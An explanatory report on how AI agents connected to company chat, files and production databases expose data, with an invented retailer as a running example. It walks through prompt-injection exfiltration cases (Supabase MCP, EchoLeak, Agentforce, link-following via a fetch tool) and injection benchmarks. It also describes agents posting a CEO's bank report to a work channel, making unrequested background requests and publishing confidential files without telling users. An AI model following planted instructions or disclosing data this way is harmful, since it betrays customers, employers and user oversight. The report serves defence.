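# Data ownership and access control when AI agents read company messages and production databases

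## What happens to company data when an AI agent reads it?

*Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy research on AI agents (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), describes an agent as a language model that works in a loop. Given a goal, the model decides on a first step, looks at the result and uses it to decide on the next step, until it has finished the task. Older chatbots, by contrast, answered once and used no outside data. An agent acts by calling tools, which are pieces of software that search a chat archive, open a file or run a database query. The model only takes in and produces text. A surrounding program, which Anthropic calls the harness in *How Claude Code works*, supplies the tools and manages the text the model receives. The text available to the model at a given moment is its context, which includes the user's question, the standing instructions and whatever the tools have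 returned so far.

Companies now connect agents to their chat, email, files and databases, often with read-only access, which lets the agent see data but not change or delete it in the source system. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) describe the benefits at their own company in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*. OpenAI has about 70,000 internal datasets, and just finding the right table could take up much of an analyst's time. Employees now ask an agent in plain language and get an answer in minutes instead of days. In one example, a user asked why usage of a feature had dipped in December, and the agent replied that a logging fault starting in mid-November had caused an undercount. A usage table would show the dip, but the explanation came from what employees had written down, and an agent that reads both can connect them.

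The available adoption figures don't measure exactly this kind of access. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey defined agents as systems that plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own, so the figures also cover agents that never read customer records. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) repeats a much higher figure from Microsoft, that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active agents built with low-code or no-code tools. This is a vendor's count of companies with any such agent, and it gives little indication of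 how widely each company uses them.

### Live queries and copied indexes

An agent reaches a company system through a connector, software that sends the agent's request to the system and returns the result. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and tools. Claude, ChatGPT and many programming tools support MCP, so a company can build one connector to its order system and use it with several assistants.

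Some connectors query the live system when a request arrives, while others search an index copied from it beforehand. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* describes both types for its Copilot assistant. A "synced" connector crawls the source and puts each item into a central index, along with a list of who may open it. It then checks periodically for changes, so the index can lag behind the source. A "federated" connector uses MCP to fetch data only on request and builds no index.

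Indexes are fast and allow search by meaning. The software turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together, and retrieves the passages nearest to the question. But the index is a sensitive second copy of the company's text, and Lahjouji and Colaco cite work that recovered text from embeddings alone. Live queries give current answers without that copy, and vendors have been moving towards them. Microsoft made its live connectors generally available in May 2026 (Bhatia, 2026, *Federated Copilot connectors*). By October, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, ChatGPT no longer offered administrator-managed syncing. Many systems still use both methods. For example, OpenAI's in-house agent runs live queries on the data warehouse, a database of company records copied for analysis, but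 searches an index of text from Slack, Google Docs and Notion.

When an AI agent queries a database through a live connector, the records it retrieves must enter the model's context for the model to use them. Microsoft describes data behind a live connector as remaining in the source system, which is true of the database as a whole but not of those records.

### One question, step by step

This section uses the example of an invented online retailer with 200 employees. In a chat channel with 40 members, the support lead tags the company's agent and asks why refunds rose in October. The agent has read-only access to the chat archive and to the production database, the live database that the shop runs on and that holds real customers' orders and addresses. In this example, the agent works roughly like Claude Tag, the Slack agent that Anthropic launched in June 2026 and describes in some detail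 in *How it works*. OpenAI offers a similar assistant for Slack and Microsoft Teams.

The tag starts a session, and the provider's cloud builds a sandbox for it, a temporary computer on which the agent can run code. The agent reads the thread and the channel's history, so even before it queries the database, its context may already contain months of messages from colleagues who had no part in the question. The agent reaches the database through a service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. An administrator decides what each channel's agent can access, and everyone in the channel gets the same access. Other products use delegated access, in which the agent acts with the permissions of whoever asked. Bhatia describes Microsoft's live connectors as working this way, and OpenAI's in-house agent does too.

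Next the model has to write a query, and for that it needs the schema: the names of the tables and columns and how they relate. Lahjouji and Colaco count the schema itself as sensitive, because it reveals what an organisation records about people. A column called `fraud_suspect` gives something away before anyone has read a row. The model might then write either of these:

```sql
SELECT product_id, COUNT(*)
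FROM refunds
WHERE refunded_at >= '2026-10-01'
  AND refunded_at <  '2026-11-01'
GROUP BY product_id;

SELECT *
FROM refunds
JOIN customers ON customers.id = refunds.customer_id
WHERE refunded_at >= '2026-10-01'
  AND refunded_at <  '2026-11-01';
```

The top query returns one line per product and no customer details. The bottom one returns every October refund with the customer's name, email address and whatever else the two tables hold. Both are read-only, and both could be a reasonable start on the support lead's question. Unless the database blocks the broader query, how the model words its query determines how many people's details leave the database.

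Suppose the counts point to one model of kettle as the source of the rise in returns. They don't explain the rise, so the agent reads the notes customers typed when they returned their kettles and searches the chat archive for the product's name. The search finds a warehouse thread about a batch with loose lids. It also returns a manager's message in that thread mentioning that the colleague who normally checks deliveries is on sick leave.

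All of this enters the context, which the harness sends to the model. Slack explains in an undated post about the original design of its AI features that the model keeps nothing between requests, so each request has to include all the material the task needs. When an agent reads a row in the second round of its loop, the harness therefore normally sends that row to the model again in the third and fourth rounds, unless it trims the row from the context. Where the data goes depends on the product. Slack ran its models in an isolated part of Amazon's cloud that the model's maker could not access. Claude Tag runs only on Anthropic's own service, according to Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*. So in the retailer's case, the customers' notes and the remark about sick leave have reached another company's machines, whether or not the final answer mentions them.

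Tool calls can also send data outside the company. If the agent looks up a few of the returned parcels on a courier's tracking service, the search terms may include names and addresses. OpenAI warns administrators that information sent to a connected service falls under that service's own terms. *We fix small bugs by dropping a 🩀 in Slack* (Orlando, 2026) gives an insider's account of this problem at a software company that sells tools to address it. The company's agent had read-only access to Slack, call recordings and a test system, but it also had a web connection and could publish code. It could therefore still copy what it had read into a web request or a public code change. The company had instructed the agent never to name a customer, but Orlando did not regard an instruction as a control, and the company added software that checks each outgoing call.

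The agent replies in the thread that refunds rose because of a faulty batch of kettles, and all 40 members can read the reply, not just the support lead. *Tag Claude in Slack* presents this as a benefit because the whole team can see and build on the answers. Slack's original features showed the output only to the person who had asked. In Claude Tag, anyone in the channel can also steer a running session by replying, so a colleague could ask "which customers complained most?" and the agent would run that query with the channel's access.

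The session then goes idle and the provider's cloud releases the sandbox, but some data remains. Anthropic keeps a transcript of what the agent read and said, even if somebody deletes the Slack thread. The agent may also save notes to its memory for later sessions, and Anthropic largely lets it choose what to save. Notes on a channel stay with that channel, but from a public channel the agent can also save notes that it will read in every channel of the workspace. A detail from the refund thread could therefore reach people who never saw the thread.

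### Exposure before the reply

A company that checks only the agent's replies would find nothing wrong with the kettle answer. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, tried to measure how much such a check misses. They wrote 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, each with a store of private fields and a list of the few that the task required. They then had one agent coordinate the work while others carried out parts of it, and recorded the final answers, the messages between agents and their shared memory. Any private field in these records that was not on the list counted as a leak.

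The final answer contained leaked data in 27.2% of these runs. Counting internal messages and memory as well, the share rose to 68.9%, so in 41.7% of runs the data leaked only in the internal messages or memory. El Yagoubi and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a separate audit of real healthcare systems, where a scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation after passing a patient's complete medical record to another agent.

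The rates are not reliable estimates for a company's agent today, because the models date from 2024, the scenarios are simulated, and the definition of a leak is strict. A field that one agent passes to another counts as a leak even if no person ever sees it. El Yagoubi and colleagues defend this definition because companies log and store internal messages, where an intruder or an infrastructure provider could read them. A reader who finds it too strict can still accept the narrower result that a final answer free of sensitive data is weak evidence that the agents didn't share such data while producing it.

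### Tables and messages

The retailer's agent drew on a database and a message archive. The database is easier to protect because its structure lets an administrator set permissions on specific parts of it. The administrator can allow access to the refunds table but not the customers table, hide the email column, or limit a login to certain rows, and knows roughly what each column contains when writing these rules.

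Unlike a database table, a chat archive has no columns to restrict. Its permissions apply to whole channels, so a person or an agent that can open a channel can read everything in it. No setting releases a sentence about loose lids and withholds one about sick leave. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic workplace data to test whether an agent can pass on the essential content of what it retrieves and hold back the sensitive material around it. Lahjouji and Colaco note that a spreadsheet or document usually has no access rules of its own, so, as with channels, an agent that can open it can read all of it.

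Permissions on messages and files also tend to be looser than anyone intended, a problem known as oversharing. Any Slack user can search a workspace's public channels, including those they never joined, and Claude Tag can run the same search unless an administrator narrows it. For years this mattered less because searching was tedious. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that permission systems were built on the assumption that enough friction would deter curious people. Agents, he said, do not get tired or frustrated. Bargury has a commercial interest in this argument because Zenity sells monitoring for agents, but it seems right. The retailer's agent can read every public channel for mentions of a kettle in the time an employee would need to open a few of them.

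Databases can hold free text just as messages do, so the two are not cleanly separated. A column of refund notes, for example, may contain a customer's phone number, a complaint about a named employee, or a medical reason for the return. Hiding the email column does not remove these details. Because customers write the notes, an agent that reads them is also open to prompt injection, in which someone plants text that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user.

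## What can an attacker do if the agent can only read?

Read-only access prevents changes to records but does not keep them secret, because stealing data only requires reading it and passing on a copy. The attacker doesn't need a login because the retailer's agent already has one, and anyone who returns a kettle can put text in front of the agent by typing it into the refund note.

### Three conditions for theft

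In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content (text or images that an attacker could have supplied), and it can send data out.

The attack works because the model receives its whole context as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts came from someone entitled to give it orders. Training a model to ignore every instruction it comes across would make it less useful. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent summarising a software issue finds that it depends on another issue and summarises both. The user never asked for the second summary but would probably want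 it. Planted instructions reach the agent by the same route but differ in who wrote them and how far they depart from the task.

Removing any one of the three conditions blocks the theft. If the agent has no access to private data, there is nothing to steal. If it reads only trusted text, it never receives the attacker's instructions. If it cannot send data out, planted text can still distort its answer, but the attacker receives no data.

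The retailer's agent meets all three conditions. Two are hard to remove because the support lead is asking about customers' refunds, and part of the explanation is in notes that customers wrote. Willison considers the remaining one, a way to send data out, the easiest to remove in most systems. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outbound web requests. By June 2025, Willison could list more than a dozen products, including Slack and ChatGPT, that had been vulnerable to this kind of theft. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, mostly by blocking the route the data had taken out.

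### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase provides databases for many web applications. In mid-2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how an attacker could steal data through its MCP connector, a case Willison retold in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025). The researchers set up a database for a customer support system and gave three parties different levels of access, as described in *When AI Has Root* by the security vendor Pomerium. A customer could only create their own tickets and messages. A human support worker could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. A developer used Cursor, a programming tool whose built-in agent connected with a credential called `service_role`. This credential is exempt from row-level security, the database rules that decide which rows each login can see.

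The attacker, posing as a customer, filed a support ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. Later the developer made an ordinary request, asking Cursor to list the latest tickets. The agent queried the tickets, which brought the attacker's message into its context, and followed the instructions. It read a table called `integration_tokens`, which held secret keys for other services, and inserted the contents into the ticket as a new message. The attacker could then read the keys by opening the ticket as any customer would.

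Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that its connector does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledged that the connector in the demonstration ran with elevated privileges. Both accounts can be true because the database correctly applied its rules, which exempt that login. If the agent had used the support worker's login, the database would have blocked the query for the secrets. The demonstration shows that a leak was possible, but Supabase said no customer had reported one through the connector.

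Read-only mode, if the database itself enforced it, would have blocked the last step, because the agent could not have inserted a message. The agent would still have read the ticket, followed the instructions in it and loaded the secret keys into its context, which would also have sent them to the model provider. Willison wrote that read-only mode removed the route this attack used to get data out, but he still saw an enormous risk in connecting an agent to a database in that mode. In read-only mode, whether the attacker gets the keys depends on what else the agent can do.

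### Ways out that read-only access leaves open

One way an attacker can get data out is through a web request. Fetching a page looks like reading from the agent's side, but it also sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and an outsider who runs that server can see the address in the logs. If the agent writes a customer's name into the address, the outsider gets the name.

Anthropic anticipated this when it gave its Claude assistant a tool for fetching pages. The tool accepted only addresses that the user had typed or that had appeared in earlier results, so Claude could not compose its own. Willison reports that in July 2026 Ayush Paul found that Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and more links behind each of them. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following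 the links in order. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

An agent with no web tool can still write a link or an image into its reply. A link sends data when somebody clicks it. An image is worse because many chat and email programs load images automatically, which sends the data as soon as the reply appears.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack of this kind that security researchers at Aim Labs discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot could read an employee's email and files but could not send email on its own. The attacker sent the employee a normal-looking message with instructions in it. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot about some company matter and Copilot's search pulled the message into the context alongside internal documents. Copilot then wrote an answer containing an image whose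 web address included confidential details from those documents. When Outlook or Teams tried to load the image, the request carried those details out of the company. The employee did not have to click anything and would have seen at most a broken image.

Microsoft had defences at several points, and the attack got past all of them:

- A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, but it missed this message because the wording resembled a request to a human colleague.
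- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
- The app loaded images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch content from any other address on request, so the data left through Microsoft's own server.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, the month before Aim Labs published it, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips such links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Those options remove untrusted content, but they also make Copilot miss relevant outside emails.

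Salesforce had a similar flaw in Agentforce, its agent for sales and customer data. Willison describes how Sasi Levi and the company Noma Security exploited it in a demonstration published in September 2025. Many companies have a public web form that turns each visitor's message into a sales record, and the researchers put their instructions in one of these forms. When an employee asked the agent about the record, the agent looked up the email addresses of other prospective customers and wrote them into the address of an image. Salesforce, too, allowed images only from approved addresses, but its list included a domain whose registration had expired, so the researchers registered the domain and received the data. Salesforce corrected the list and added a control that stops the agent from producing links to addresses the company does not trust.

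The agent did not need to change a record in either case. Both flaws also depended on a list of approved addresses that seemed safe until someone checked what each address could do.

An attacker can also get data out through the agent's other connectors. A company may give its agent read-only access to the database and, separately, permission to send email or create tickets. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested 50 scenarios in which an agent read planted text through one business service and the harm occurred through another. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent and no added filter, 68% of the attacks succeeded. If the retailer lets its agent open enquiries with the courier, planted text in a refund note could lead the agent to put other customers' details in an enquiry. An administrator who checks only the database connector would miss this risk.

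Finally, the reply itself may reach an attacker. In the retailer's channel, this could happen only if one of the 40 members were an outsider, such as a supplier invited as a guest. With an agent that drafts answers to customers, the risk exists in every conversation, because whoever wrote the untrusted text also gets the reply.

### What Supabase changed, and what it says the changes cannot do

Supabase's connector offers a read-only mode and settings that confine the agent to one project or switch off groups of tools. After the demonstration, its engineers also wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them. They tested the warnings on weaker models, which are more likely to follow planted instructions, and experimented with classifiers for dangerous content. Supabase concluded that these guardrails "reduced risk but did not eliminate it", and called prompt injection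 the main concern even in read-only mode. It advises against ever connecting an agent directly to production data, and recommends using a development database or an anonymised copy instead.

A developer building an application can easily follow this advice, because test data is enough. The advice is less helpful to the support lead. Companies connect agents to production data because it contains the answers they need. A development database has no October refunds in it, and an anonymised copy answers the support lead's question only if it keeps the part of the notes that explains the refunds.

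Supabase also recommends that a person approve each tool call, but warns that people tire of doing so. In a study of 1,053 paid developers, described by Willison in August 2026, Anthropic replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic had an interest in human review looking weak, because it published the result to support its own alternative, an automatic check that it says would have blocked 89% of those commands. Even so, a query that reads one table too many is much harder to spot than the commands in the study.

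### How often models follow planted instructions

Attack success rates in tests published in 2026 range from 0% to more than 80%. Much of this spread comes from differences in test design, which matters as much as the rate itself.

The largest is a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with British and US government AI institutes and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios placed the model in the middle of a task and let the participant write text in one place, such as the body of an email. An attempt succeeded if the model carried out a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave a final reply that met set criteria, such as hiding what it had done.

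Participants successfully attacked every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that call business tools, the type closest to the retailer's, failed more often (4.82%) than coding agents (2.51%). One attack template worked with only small changes in 21 of the scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that the models share a weakness.

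These rates overstate the danger in one respect, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, whereas a stranger filling in a refund form would have to guess. But the rates also count every failed draft, and an attacker needs only one success. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

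Dingeto and Leeney tested a setting closer to an office. They built imitations of 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and had a model write new planted text for each run, with up to five tries. Attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 81% against Gemini 3 Flash, with the other six models in between. These rates are high partly because they kept only the 215 of 1,731 candidate scenarios in which an attack had already worked at least partly on Claude Haiku 4.5. They also counted partial successes. They describe the rates as an upper bound and put more weight on how the models rank.

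The planted text in this test exploited something the user had left open, for instance by presenting a different recipient as the current one for a report, rather than telling the agent to ignore its user. Attacks that required the agent to overstep an explicit limit in the request, such as an instruction to update only the description, succeeded at most 2% of the time, so a precisely worded request gives some protection. The best of four existing open-source filters caught only about a tenth of the attacks. Dingeto and Leeney, who work for StackOne, a company that sells software integrations, trained their own filter, which cut the success rate on vulnerable scenarios from 86–88% to about 11%.

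*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) supports Supabase's approach of warning the model. It tested 19 models on 40 long command-line tasks, and 19.6% of attacks succeeded overall. On a harder subset with five models, an explicit instruction to disregard planted commands cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. With that instruction, some models completed more of their ordinary tasks and others completed fewer.

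The average reported by Nguyen and colleagues is a poor guide to current products because it includes several old models, but newer models were not always safer. GPT-5 followed planted instructions in 26.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the planted text as a necessary part of the job and also completed the user's task. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% worked again. Because the harness also affects the result, a company can't judge its own risk from a score for the model alone.

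The developers' own figures for models released in mid-2026 are much lower. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against one version of GPT-5.6. When the instructions arrived through tools and outside content, as they would in a refund note, the average success rates for three versions ranged from 2.94% to 3.77%. Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. On a Gray Swan benchmark that allows 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the later Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for this type of attack.

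An attack is much more likely to succeed if the attacker can try it repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a strong attack got through to that model 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within a hundred. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios withstand almost any number of tries while others fail quickly. An attacker who can file refund notes all month has time to look for scenarios where the attack works.

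Results also vary with the agent's task. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Most of these tests also cover harms other than theft, such as planting a fault in code. An agent that can only read has fewer ways to comply with an attacker, so none of these rates directly measures the chance of losing customer data.

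The strongest result so far comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test coding agents in July 2026 with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the automatic check running. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any such check could catch an instruction to install a harmless-looking software package that itself steals data. Dziemian and colleagues warn that attackers have adapted to and broken earlier defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Gray Swan repeats its competition with new scenarios for this reason, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026.

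Christodorescu and colleagues object to any reliance on the model. A conventional access control refuses a forbidden request every time, while a model that refuses 99% of the time leaves a gap that an attacker can search for. The mid-2026 results weaken this argument in practice, because a gap that attackers can't find in hundreds of attempts is less useful to most of them. But the results don't refute it, because a test can only cover the attacks that somebody thought to try. After 6,000 attempts to trick an AI assistant failed in a public challenge, Willison (2026) still advised against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. An agent with read-only access can still cause such damage, because the retailer cannot recall its customers' records once an attacker has a copy.

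## How do agents disclose data when nobody attacks them?

An agent can disclose company data even when every message it reads is honest and its user wants nothing improper. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that most research on leaks has studied attackers, although harmless requests can also expose sensitive information. The AI safety institutes of South Korea and Singapore, where they work, jointly tested whether agents can carry out ordinary multi-step tasks without leaking data. Agents often need personal or confidential data to work effectively, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute notes in *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), so keeping all sensitive data away from them would not be practical.

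Agents leak data without an attacker in three main ways. An agent may show an employee a file that the employee could always have opened but would never have found. A rule meant to keep certain material away from the agent may fail. Or the agent may get the right information with permission and then put it in the wrong place. Tidying up file permissions helps with the first problem but does almost nothing for the last.

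Nobody has a reliable count of these leaks. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the data security company Cyera, attempted one. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with a language model and reviewed the results by hand. They found 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker. Their breakdown lists 22 incidents of exposed data or secrets and 65 of deleted data or code. These figures are rough, since the categories add up to 218, not 188 or the study's wider total of 344. One of the exposures, involving 3.7 million customer records from a Sears chatbot, looks more like a badly configured database than a disclosure by an agent.

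Halamish and Tokarev believe that exposures are heavily under-reported, which seems likely. When an agent deletes a production database, people notice, but a company may never learn that a confidential paragraph reached the wrong reader. If it does learn, it has little reason to announce it.

### Files that were always open

Microsoft says that Copilot shows employees only the company material they already have permission to view. According to John, Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks companies face when they introduce Copilot, and publishes a guide to fixing it. Both statements can be true because a permission check tests whether the system lets a person open a file, not whether anyone meant to give them access. Many employees can open far more than anyone intended because of sites shared with the whole company, public links, and groups whose access nobody has reviewed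 in years.

Suppose the retailer's finance director wrote a plan to cut the returns team and put it on a shared site so that two colleagues could edit it. The director chose the quickest setting, which gave access to everyone in the company. Nobody else opened the file because nobody else knew it was there. Later, the support lead's agent searches the company's files for "returns" and "October", finds the plan and mentions in its answer that the team will shrink in the new year. If the agent uses the support lead's own permissions, it has broken no rule. If it uses a service account, whether it can read the plan depends on the access an administrator has given that account.

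The support lead never went looking for the plan. With an older search tool, an employee would have had to type something like "redundancies" to find it. An agent chooses its own search terms, opens whatever looks relevant and quotes from it. John's article takes its title from a comedy sketch about this difference. In the sketch, an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals, and it advises her to plan around losing her job in February, citing a file marked "Don't Share". Brenda is fictional, but Michael Bargury of the vendor Zenity told John, from recollection rather than measurement, that his company had seen many cases of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had access to it.

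Security software is also unlikely to raise an alarm in such a case, because an authorised person has used an approved tool to open a file the system allows them to open.

A company can find many of these files before it switches an agent on, but most large companies apparently don't look thoroughly. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey by Syskit, which sells governance software for Microsoft 365. Syskit questioned 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees. Seventy-six percent had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data. Only 43% said they had first completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing.

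The survey also gives an idea of what a review would find:

- 41% of the organisations left sites in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files, open to all staff without restrictions.
- 35% said that former employees' files were still available to current users.
- 33% had files shared with "Everyone".

Syskit benefits from alarming answers, and some of the figures are less alarming than they look. A site open to all staff may hold only the holiday calendar. In the survey, 39% of organisations confirmed a security incident linked to misconfiguration or excessive access in the past two years. The more striking figure of 90% includes those that only suspected one, and the question was not about AI. The answers about tracking access are more informative. While 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, only 4% could produce a full access report for an auditor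 within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer. An hour is a demanding deadline, but a company that needs days to work out who can open a file can't easily predict what its agent will find.

A second survey suggests that data exposure often involves approved tools. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the results of the survey, which the security company BlackFog commissioned. Of 400 IT security decision-makers at large British and American companies, 47% had experienced exposure of sensitive data through AI tools. Among organisations that had an incident, 77% said it involved a tool the company had approved. Of all respondents, 56% said that agents acting for employees fell outside their existing controls. The 47% does not measure oversharing alone, because the survey also covers employees who type confidential material into a chatbot themselves.

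Neither survey included companies as small as the retailer. The retailer has fewer old files to check than a company with 5,000 employees, but it probably has nobody whose job is to check them.

### The Copilot error of February 2026

Companies can label an email or file, for example as "Confidential", and set a data loss prevention policy, which restricts what software may do with labelled material. A company might use such a policy to keep confidential emails out of an AI assistant altogether, even when the employee using it is allowed to read them.

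In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that this protection had failed in Copilot Chat. According to John, a code error let the assistant summarise emails labelled confidential in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite policies meant to prevent this. Microsoft said it had addressed the problem.

The error was less serious than a leak to strangers, because the emails were in the users' own folders and a summary would usually tell them nothing new. But the policy was meant to control what the model received, and it failed to do that. This failure is especially serious for drafts, because people write things in them that they later decide not to send, such as a first offer in a settlement or the opening of a dismissal letter.

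A customer would have had trouble noticing the error because the assistant's answer would have looked like any other useful summary. Only someone who remembered both the label and the policy would have seen anything wrong. The company could have caught the error by putting a labelled email containing an invented word in each folder and asking Copilot about the word, though a test of the inbox alone might well have missed it.

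Another difference from oversharing is that only the vendor can fix this failure. The retailer can correct a careless sharing setting on its own files, but when the vendor's software ignores a correct setting, the retailer can only detect the error, switch the assistant off and wait for a fix.

### The right report in the wrong channel

*Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes a personal "CFO" agent that Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up to send him a monthly report on his own bank accounts. Mac gave the agent read-only access to the accounts and told it to report only to him, in a group chat with his agents named "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report in the "Exec-team" channel of his company's Slack. The report showed Mac's personal balance, savings and biggest expenses of the month.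 His head of product wrote to him, assuming that he had meant to post the company's balance.

The data leaked through Slack. The bank connection worked as intended, and the agent changed nothing in the accounts. Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, but all of them shared the same connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) identifies the product as Grok Bot and reports that the agents ran on one shared cloud computer. Mac had separated his finances from his work in the instructions and in the names he gave things, but the software did not enforce that separation, so nothing stopped the message when the agent confused two similar names. After the leak, Mac disconnected everything, including his calendars and his bank.

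Heaton, who runs such reviews for small firms, warns businesses about the reverse mistake, in which a personal agent connected to a work mailbox carries company information into a private chat. The company may not know about the connection, because Microsoft by default lets employees approve an app's access to their own mailbox without asking an administrator.

Such an agent may also read more than its owner expects. Heaton cites research from November 2026 by NewCore, a company that sells a product for controlling agents' requests. Over five days, two Grok Bots on employees' accounts made 31 requests to calendars, email, Slack and other services while nobody was talking to them. One employee declined a daily morning check-in four times, but the requests continued. None of the 31 requests appeared in the bots' chat history. The bots obtained no data, because NewCore held every request for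 approval and nobody approved any. The developer, xAI, told NewCore that these background check-ins were a built-in feature. It has since added a setting that lets administrators turn them off, but they are on by default.

Mac's report went to colleagues, but a much larger leak that became public in September 2026 was visible to anyone with a web browser. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that Glow found more than 13,000 images that AI coding agents had left in public code repositories. Some showed customer records or unreleased features. *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* (Ferreira, 2026) adds that the affected organisations included Fortune 500 companies and a frontier AI lab. *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to the leak as "PixelLeak".

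Coding agents often take screenshots to check that a page looks right or to show a colleague what they changed. These screenshots also capture everything else on the page. If one of the retailer's developers asks an agent to move a button on the refunds page, the screenshot may include the name and address of a customer whose refund was open at the time. A filter that searches outgoing text for email addresses will miss one in an image unless it can also read images. The list includes firms with large security teams, so it is hard to blame carelessness at a few small companies.

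### Cyberhaven's publishing experiment

In the cases above, data leaked through a shared connection or a public repository. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes an experiment in which the data security company Cyberhaven tested what agents do when their job includes publishing and some of the material is confidential.

Cyberhaven built a simulated marketing workflow and asked agents to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could read relevant internal documents, including confidential board materials and customer data. The sensitive documents were marked as confidential. A simulated user could answer questions, but when an agent asked for authorisation, the user told it to use its own judgement.

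The researchers tested five models in a total of 100 runs. A Taiwanese news item, 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), identifies the models as DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi K3, Qwen and GPT-6.1. It also reports that agents leaked information even though the prompt explicitly asked for confidentiality.

The agents made confidential information public in 87 of the 100 runs. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, disclosed it in 57 of their 60 runs, and in 16 of those they made entire confidential files public. The other two models, Claude and GPT-6.1, disclosed it in 30 of their 40 runs.

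The agents often recognised during the task that the material was confidential and published it anyway. In 69 of the 87 disclosures, the agent had not mentioned the material to the user before publishing it. In 54 of the 87, it published before the user had replied to anything, so a refusal would have come too late.

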